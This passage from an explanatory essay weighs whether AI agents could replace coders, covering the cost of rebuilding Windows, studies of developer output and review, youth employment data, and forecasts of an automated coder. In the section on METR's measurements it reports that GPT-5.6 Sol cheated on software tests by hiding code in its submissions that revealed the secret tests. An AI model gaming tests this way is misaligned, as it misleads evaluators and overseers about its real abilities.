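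Larger projects cost more per line, but Boehm's exponents don't raise the cost enough to make copying Windows impractical. With an exponent of 1.05, each line of Windows would take 1.5 times as much work as a line of gotree, and with 1.20 it would take five times as much. This would raise the estimate based on gotree to between $1.2 million and $3.9 million. Microsoft's competitors could afford that, so they would already be ordering their own copies if this were the only problem.

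### Who would write the specification?

TestSuiteBench's specifications have a median of about 5,600 words for programs with a median of about 7,000 lines, or roughly 0.8 words per line. At that rate Windows would need

0.8 × 50,000,000 = 40 million words.

Symphony suggests a similar figure. Its specification has roughly 13,000 words, and Gonzalez's estimate of the specification's size relative to the code implies a program of about 13,000 lines.

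Someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than a year to finish the 40-million-word document. If a person can write and check 1,000 words a day, writing it would take 40,000 working days, or about 180 person-years. At the median programmer's pay, that labor would cost $15 million, about 19 times the price of the code by the gotree estimate.

Even 1,000 words a day is probably optimistic, because someone has to decide what each sentence should require, and departments that depend on one another have to agree. A language model could write the text much faster, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for TestSuiteBench, but in that case it could work from the tests of finished programs. For a new operating system, the model would have to invent the requirements or ask for them.

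In 2008, under pressure from competition authorities, Microsoft published more than 30,000 pages on the protocols that Windows uses to communicate with other Microsoft products. At 400 words a page, that is 12 million words, nearly a third of the estimate for the whole system. The pages cover only the messages that other programs need to understand and leave out most of what happens inside Windows.

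Even 40 million words would not settle everything. *How Might Generative AI Change Programming?*, an essay from 2022, points out that users find some requirements easy to state, such as that warehouse software must cope with stock that is split up and sent to another warehouse before it reaches a customer. But a typical specification omits much of the detail that people expect in good software and notice mainly when it is wrong. For an operating system, this might include what happens when a laptop's battery runs out during an update, or where a window should go when the user unplugs a second screen.

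### What the price per line leaves out

Some of the hardest requirements for Windows concern programs that Microsoft didn't write. In *How Microsoft Lost the API War* (2004), the programmer Joel Spolsky describes how SimCity, a popular game, sometimes used memory it had just released. Earlier versions of Windows didn't reuse that memory immediately, so nobody noticed. Windows 95 did, and the game crashed. Microsoft's developers made Windows 95 recognise SimCity and wait before reusing the memory.

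A specification written in advance would not have included this, because nobody knew about the fault in the game. A coder who followed the document perfectly would have produced a version of Windows that broke SimCity, and most customers would have blamed Windows. Similar cases across the tens of thousands of programs that people run on Windows make up a large hidden part of its specification.

Two projects give direct evidence of how long this part takes people to reproduce. Volunteers began Wine, which lets Windows programs run on Linux, in 1993 and released version 1.0 in 2008. ReactOS, an attempt to rebuild Windows itself, dates from the late 1990s, and in 2025 its developers still described it as unfinished alpha software. These projects had far fewer people than Microsoft, and Windows kept changing while they worked. But much like an agent in ProgramBench, their developers started with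 a program they could run and no source code. Agents could run far more experiments than volunteers can, so they might progress much faster, but they would still have to find out which of those tens of thousands of programs fail, and why.

Hardware drivers, the programs that let an operating system control a printer or a graphics card, cause similar difficulties. They make up well over half of Linux, which had about 40 million lines by early 2025. Devices don't always behave as their manuals describe, and the only way to find out is to test them. An agent can run a gotree test thousands of times an hour in its container, but it can't test a printer until someone has bought and connected one. Microsoft can leave many drivers to the manufacturers, but a company with a new operating system would first have to persuade them to write some.

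The parts also have to work together. Fifty million lines are equivalent to 3,125 programs the size of gotree, which could interact in

3,125 × 3,124 / 2 ≈ 4.9 million pairs.

Most pairs of parts would never affect each other. If one in a thousand did, there would still be almost 4,900 connections to specify and test, and some faults involve three or more parts. Microsoft's restart of Vista shows that thousands of experienced people can lose control of such a system. Agents in SpecBench also had more trouble of this kind with longer programs.

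Individual errors add up too. The best copies of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests. If each of the 3,125 parts had one such fault, the whole system would have 3,125, not counting faults in how the parts work together. That might be acceptable in a commercial product. Windows 2000 sold well even though a leaked internal Microsoft memo put the number of "potential known defects" above 63,000 when it was released. Microsoft disputed that these were all real bugs.

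Passing tests gives less assurance about security, because attackers look for cases the tests missed. In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the security faults it fixed each year involved unsafe use of memory. Agents writing in Rust could avoid many of these, as they did with Bun. But they could still make a mistake in the rules about which user may open which file, and neither Rust's compiler nor an ordinary test would necessarily catch it. Proving such properties took a lot of work even for seL4, which is a very small kernel.

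### How much of the code is necessary?

All of these estimates assume that an operating system needs 50 million lines. Alan Kay, a computer scientist who helped develop the first computers with windows and icons, thought most of that code was avoidable. From 2006 to 2012 he led STEPS, a project at the Viewpoints Research Institute that tried to cover roughly what people do with Windows, Office, a web browser and an email program in about 20,000 lines, including the compilers for the project's own languages.

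Kay's group saved code by making each part very general. In STEPS, one graphics system drew everything, whereas Windows has traditionally used separate parts to draw text, buttons and windows. A programmer could therefore rotate a whole STEPS window, contents included, by adding about two lines. The group also designed small languages for particular problems. Its tools for building languages took fewer than 2,000 lines, and a new language usually needed one or two hundred more. A program in a language made for graphics can be very short because it contains little except the mathematics.

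The group showed that much of this worked, but it didn't produce a replacement for Windows. Its software was slow in places, and it didn't have to run twenty years of other companies' programs or support every printer. The code for those two jobs is the hardest to shorten. A clever design can avoid having five ways to draw a rectangle, but Windows needs its special treatment for SimCity because of how SimCity works, which no redesign of Windows can change. In Brooks's terms, Kay removed a great deal of accidental difficulty, but compatibility has become an essential difficulty of Windows because its customers depend on it.

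STEPS also shows how misleading a price per line can be. At gotree's rate, the 20,000 lines of STEPS would cost $314. COCOMO's simple formula estimates less than five person-years of work, but even five people working for five years would have put in 25. Most of the effort went into finding a design that needed so few lines. Agents have tended to produce designs that need many lines, as with Cursor's browser, although better planning later made Cursor's copy of SQLite much shorter.

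This suggests a different test, in which an AI system is asked to build a new operating system that does what most people need but doesn't have to run old software. The specification might be a few hundred thousand words instead of 40 million, and agents could choose a much simpler design. Such a system could be a considerable achievement and still have few users, because people choose an operating system largely for the programs that run on it.

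### How close agents have come

The agents' attempts so far fall far short of either version of the task. The largest program in SpecBench was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines, roughly 0.2% of the size of Windows, and a kernel has no windows, settings or printer menus. In his account of Cursor's browser, Lin mentions another experiment, in which agents had written 1.2 million lines of a Windows 7 emulator, a program meant to let Windows 7 run inside another system. He doesn't say how much of Windows worked, and the browser is a reason not to judge such projects by their length.

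Microsoft itself would have a better starting point because it has the source code and the tests. Its task would be closer to the translation of Bun than to gotree. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer there, wrote that he wanted to use AI to eliminate all of Microsoft's C and C++ code by 2030. His target was a million lines per engineer per month. At that rate, 50 engineers could translate 50 million lines in a month. He soon explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

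Bun shows how ambitious Hunt's target is. Sumner's agents exceeded the target rate during the translation itself, but the project averaged less than 150,000 lines a month when the 14 weeks before the stable release are included, even assuming one engineer did all the later work. Windows would also have far more users than Bun, and they would run into faults that its tests had missed.

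## What has happened to programmers' output and jobs

Hunt set his target in lines of code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company chose an easier measure, accepted pull requests, and aimed to double the number per engineer within a year. The company roughly doubled it in ten months, but by then AI tools were also doing much of the reviewing. Other data suggest that far less of the extra code ends up in finished products. Fewer young Americans are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but the employment figures don't yet show that AI systems have replaced coders.

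### One company's attempt to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used records of 196,212 pull requests to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at an unnamed company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use, so its results are probably closer to a best case than an average one.

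The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed over that period too, so the increase doesn't show how much AI tools contributed. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't wouldn't show this either, because the first to adopt it were already the most productive. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while similar colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be 30/22, or a gain of about 36%.

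By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the total gain reached 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain could be due to chance. The tools very likely increased output, but the size of the increase is much less clear.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers also worked only about one more day a month. But nobody measured whether the extra changes were useful.

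The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% was too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the company's average gain is probably too high an estimate for a programmer who maintains an old system, such as a twenty-year-old payroll system.

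Claude Code, the main tool by then, cost the company $856 per developer in April 2026. That is about 18 hours' pay for the median programmer, or a tenth of a month's wages. A 46% gain in pull requests would be well worth the expense if the new ones were as valuable as the old ones and took no more work to review.

### Review became the limit

By April 2026, the company's number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests with no human reviewer therefore grew about ninefold.

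People also looked less closely at the rest. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer. The pattern also appears in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

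He and colleagues call the share of pull requests that the company accepted "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. This is weak evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because a lenient reviewer can keep the acceptance rate high by letting bad changes through, and a fault like the placeholder memory size in Bun may not cause trouble until a very large project exposes it. In METR's experiment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, so removing human reviewers may well let more faults into the product.

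If a company saves money partly by checking less, we don't know whether its agents are cheaper than coders at equal reliability.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra code further, until people could download the program. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, partly with data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

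The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. A release is a numbered version of a program that its developers publish for others to use.

| What the developer produced | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
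| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but the total number of downloads or ratings that new apps received in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them yet.

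This is compatible with the doubling at He and colleagues' company. Both studies found that developers who use AI submit many more pull requests, but He and colleagues didn't count releases or customers. After a developer submits a change, other people may have to review it, decide whether it belongs in the next version, and persuade someone to use the result. AI tools have sped up these steps much less than writing code.

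Demirer and colleagues describe the effect with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for too little of another. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. They estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage in which code and human effort count equally, the formula is

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

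where code, effort and output all start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays at 1, output rises to about 1.24. If code increases without limit, output still gets no higher than 1.26. A company that already has almost three times as much code would gain almost nothing from writing it even faster, unless people could also do the other steps faster or AI systems took some of them over.

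The number of releases may understate the gain. A company that doubles the improvements in each monthly version still makes 12 releases a year. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where coders are especially likely to work from someone else's specification.

Even so, the result is not reassuring for coders. Suppose that a company wants 30% more releases, each needs as many pull requests as before, and every developer submits 2.5 times as many. The company then needs only

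1.3 / 2.5 ≈ 0.52

times as many developers, as long as the reviewers can keep up. Whether companies cut jobs therefore depends on how much more software they want, and on how much of a developer's time goes into work that pull requests don't measure.

### Why a share of code isn't a share of jobs

By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company were labeled as AI-written. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says over 80%. Both companies sell AI coding tools.

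A company where AI writes 75% or 90% of the code does not necessarily need 75% or 90% fewer programmers. If a programmer still writes 1,000 lines a month and an agent adds another 4,000, AI writes 80% of the code, but the programmer does as much work as before. The extra lines may not be worth much either, since the developers studied by Demirer and colleagues produced 17 times as many lines but only 30% more releases.

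The share of code written by AI also doesn't show who chose the task, explained it to the agent and corrected the result. At He and colleagues' company, total pull requests tripled while the number per active developer doubled, so the number of people submitting them must have grown by about half. Some were probably managers who had rarely written code before, since managers had the largest percentage gain from adopting AI. But the company clearly didn't need fewer people to direct and submit the work, even when AI wrote most of the code.

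### Programmers and software developers

US employment statistics count programmers separately from software developers, who also design the software. The 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and, for developers, O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The newest projections for both jobs come from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republished them.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
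|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2024 | 121,200 | 1,693,800 |
| Projected change, 2024–2034 | −6% | +16% |
| Projected change, 2025–2035 | −7.3% | +10.2% |

Programmer is the occupation closest to the pure coder, and it is already small, with about one programmer for every 14 developers. Even before AI agents could build much on their own, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of programmer jobs to fall 9.6% between 2023 and 2033.

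The outlook for developers has changed more. The earlier edition projected 1,961,400 developer jobs in 2034, while the newer one projects 1,892,600 in 2035. That is still an increase of about 175,000 jobs in ten years, more than the number of programmers in 2024.

These projections are poor evidence about whether AI will replace coders, because they largely assume that it won't do so quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, because the Bureau has no data on how much faster AI will make each industry. The Bureau adjusts for new technology only when the evidence is convincing, and warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster.

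According to New Bearings, an anonymous website, the government's monthly household survey shows that the number of programmers fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, almost four times the decline that the Bureau now projects for a whole decade. But programmers hold only about 0.07% of US jobs, so the survey can include very few of them, and the estimate could easily be far off. Part of any fall may also come from programmers being given new job titles for the same work.

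### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records are more reliable than a small survey. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compared the top two-fifths with the rest.

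From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing one by the other gives

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so young workers' employment in exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. In the exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

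The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave or lose them. We would expect this if companies used AI for tasks they once gave to beginners, or expected to do so soon. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and young workers' employment hadn't fallen in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

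But the 19% covers other exposed occupations besides coding, such as bookkeeping, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same result after leaving out all computer occupations. Young software developers' base pay also grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time. That would be surprising if employers no longer wanted them, although it could happen if companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

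AI may not have caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have affected graduates' education or the demand for them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to nine. This adjustment could remove part of AI's effect, because language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks. AI's effect could therefore be anywhere between nine and 18 points, or outside that range if other factors contributed.

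ADP's clients aren't typical of the country's employers either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as an early description of what has happened and don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

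### The case for remote work

A rival explanation is that companies became less willing to hire beginners once their staff worked from home. A junior programmer who sits next to an experienced one can ask many small questions a day, and the experienced programmer can see when the junior is stuck. Both are harder when they work from home, so beginners learn more slowly and take more effort to supervise.

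Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compared the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. AI tends to be most useful in jobs that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to it. When they estimated the two effects separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of an occupation's new hires, relative to low exposure. When they estimated both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

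Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022. ChatGPT came out only that November, so AI can hardly have caused the first months of the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment for remote work, and their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points. They also found a gap among occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and they classified workers as junior by role and work history rather than by age.

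This dispute is particularly hard to settle for coders because software developers are near the top of both rankings. Comparing them with electricians or janitors therefore can't show whether AI or remote work reduced junior hiring. Comparing software companies that adopted AI at different times but had the same rules about working from home would be more useful. However, companies choose when to adopt AI, and early adopters may already be planning to hire differently.

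The two explanations can both be right. Forked Lightning argues that remote work prepared the way for AI by turning junior office work into separate tasks that people could hand over in writing. A ticket that tells a remote junior exactly what to change is also a good prompt for an agent. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on employment, and their data end in 2025.

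That end date matters a great deal for coders because agents rarely built a complete program from a specification before 2026. Most of the employment data therefore come from a period when AI tools helped programmers but could seldom replace one. Even the payroll data end in June 2026. If the newer agents do replace coders, it will take some time for companies to change their hiring and for the statistics to show it.

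### Outsourcing firms

Programming work at India's large outsourcing companies is closer to implementing detailed specifications than it is at most employers. Much of their business is building and maintaining software that clients in other countries have specified. Companies that charge by the hour lose income when AI agents shorten the work, unless clients order more of it.

The largest, Tata Consultancy Services, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce. Most were in middle and senior positions, whereas an AI system that replaced coders would probably affect juniors first. The chief executive said the company couldn't find suitable work for some employees' skills and denied that gains from AI were the reason. An outsourcing company has an interest in denying this, since clients who thought AI had made the work much cheaper would ask for lower prices.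 The cuts also came too early to reflect the newer agents, so they are weak evidence either way.

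## Forecasts of an automated coder

Employment statistics lag behind events, so anyone deciding now whether to become a coder needs a forecast. The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2026 he saw a 50% chance that AI systems could take over a leading AI company's coding work by mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland said mid-2030. In November the group expected an even more capable system in 2027. Experts in surveys give dates decades later, mostly for much harder milestones.

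### What the forecasts are about

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI system so capable that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would fire its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the group's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, used a slightly stricter milestone, the superhuman coder, which could do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

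Both milestones require more than implementing specifications. Engineers at an AI company seldom receive a finished specification. They have to work out why a training run on thousands of processors has failed, or write software for an experiment nobody has tried before. An AI system could build every program in Zero2Repo and still be unable to do this work, so AI could be capable of the narrower job of implementing specifications some years before an automated coder arrives.

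The definition also describes a forced choice that companies don't face. If engineers and AI systems work better together than either does alone, a company could have an automated coder and still keep all its engineers. The forecasts are about the company with the best AI systems, working on its own code, so they are little help in predicting when an insurer could use such a system on a twenty-year-old payroll program.

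### Extrapolating from 16 hours

The group's original model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs for the task. It then fits a curve that relates the AI model's chance of success to this human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

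In spring 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings needed to get there is

log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

At four months per doubling, roughly the recent pace, seven doublings would take 28 months. Counting from April 2026, a model would reach a time horizon of one working year in August 2028. But the trend since 2019 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has a doubling time of seven months, which would move the date to May 2030.

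An employer would probably want a coder who succeeds more than half the time. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) for a stricter standard is

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. The real gap can be much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which is about 11 times shorter. If Mythos Preview has the same gap, its 80% horizon is about an hour and a half, and a working year is more than ten doublings away.

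| Success rate required for year-long tasks | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| 80% | October 2029 | May 2032 |

The dates differ by almost four years, although they all start from the same model and aim for the same length of task.

For the April forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of four months and required an 80% horizon of one year. The table gives October 2029 for those assumptions, but his median was mid-2028, largely because his model lets the doublings speed up. A system that can do a year's work may already have most of the skills it needs for two years' work, and better AI systems also help to develop the next ones. When one reader changed the December 2025 version of the model so that every doubling was equally hard, its forecast for the automated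 coder was 2042.

The required horizon is also a judgement. Kokotajlo lowered it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

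Critics doubt that the horizon means much outside METR's tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. A program scores every task, the model doesn't have to work with anyone else, and mistakes along the way seldom have serious consequences. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that goals in real workplaces can change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

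The 2025 forecast used a second method, "benchmarks and gaps", to correct for this. It estimated when AI systems would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added the time needed to get from there to real engineering work. The correction is reasonable, but the estimated size of each gap is mostly guesswork.

METR's time horizons may understate what AI systems can do as narrow coders, because the specification already sets out what the program should do and a good acceptance suite can score the result automatically. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, where its author had expected a factor of four. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

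Twenty times 16 hours is 320 hours, or eight working weeks, which is consistent with the weeks-long tasks in MirrorCode. A working year is fewer than three doublings beyond that, so at four months per doubling a model would reach it around March 2027. If the horizon is instead METR's divided by 2.5, the date is January 2029. The dates for the two kinds of work are therefore nearly two years apart, even with the same model and trend, and a company without good acceptance tests should probably plan for the later one.

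### Why METR needed new measurements

These calculations all start from 16 hours, which is close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A test can measure a model's ability only if it includes enough tasks that the model can't do. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the times for the rest.

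The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval spans 15 months of progress. METR's March correction of a curve-fitting mistake had a much smaller effect, lowering recent horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress.

Cheating made the measurements even less certain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating attempts, and METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

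Adding longer tasks, the obvious solution, is expensive, and someone has to spend weeks on each task to time it. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* expects that longer tasks would also make the results less meaningful, because few tasks that take a person more than 16 hours are fully self-contained.

METR has therefore started to use other measurements alongside the old one. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) chose five hard tasks, one of which was to train a small language model faster on a limited budget. It has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed, and that the six models METR tested had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. Above a model's horizon,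 a person achieved more for the same money. This result is very different from the cheap rebuilding of gotree, but the agent that rebuilt gotree had a program to copy, whereas finding a new way to speed up a heavily optimised program is research.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's updated results. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and tasks that need judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models' weakness in judgement is a reason to doubt that a full automated coder will arrive soon. It matters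 less for a narrow coder that works from a finished specification, though even that coder has to decide what to test.

### From hours to speed-up

In August the AI Futures Project added a method that doesn't need a time horizon. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and 20 as the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. This gives

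5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028.

The forecast's weak point is its estimate of the current uplift. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which would move the date up to September 2027. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, and starting from 1.04 gives May 2030. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their own speed.

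In the comments, a reader raised the more basic objection that an engineer could work 20 times faster with an AI system that produces nothing usable alone, in which case a company that fired its engineers would get nothing. Uplift measures how well people and AI systems work together, but an automated coder has to work without people. The group's full model includes the point at which AI systems can handle every coding task alone, but the group has to infer that point from how quickly uplift is rising.

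The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three methods produced similar dates for Kokotajlo. He took some encouragement from this, although he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. His co-author Brendan Halstead was less confident, giving an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning" that his forecasts and Kokotajlo's hadn't moved closer together.

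The August dates lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic, for which it analysed the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an estimate of 1.9 times, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

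In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. Since AI research involves a lot of programming, the system would almost certainly be an automated coder too.

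The study is the best evidence so far that progress has sped up, but it covers one company, which removed parts of the report before publication. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If their coding uplift were really that large, Kokotajlo's formula would predict an automated coder in four months. But METR also found that people still directed the research, which suggests that AI can speed up work greatly well before anyone is ready to remove people from it.

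### Slower forecasts

One reason to expect slower progress is that companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as fast as they have. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 to it. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of AI companies' spending on computing, so it could grow quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total spending on computing. The post therefore predicts that in 2026 or 2027 horizons will return to their pre-2024 pace, doubling about every seven or eight months. METR's study suggests that this slowdown hasn't happened at Anthropic yet.

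In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam discusses results on OpenAI's own research tasks. By his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success stayed near 15 minutes of human work while their benchmark scores kept rising. If so, ability on benchmarks isn't carrying over to the work an automated coder would have to do. Fifteen minutes is also about a sixth of the 80% horizon estimated above for Mythos Preview, a larger gap than Redwood found for AI companies' internal tasks. But research tasks often require deciding what is worth trying, which a specification has already settled for the coder.

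The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Much of the difference comes from the definition, which requires a system to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, teaching and management. Someone could accept these dates and still expect an automated coder in 2028. The Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

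The research group AI Impacts has asked about coding more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports its survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that an AI system could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Agents could probably do that by late 2026. The researchers also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year difference probably reflects the wording of the questions more than the technology.

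### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. That clearly didn't happen across the industry. Even at Anthropic, AI wrote only a little over 80% of merged code in May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline. The share had been tiny when he spoke, so he was right that it would grow but wrong about how soon. He also didn't specify whose code he meant or whether he was counting scripts that people run once and delete. Amodei added that programmers would still have to decide what the program should do and make the main design choices, so he wasn't predicting that AI would replace them within six months.

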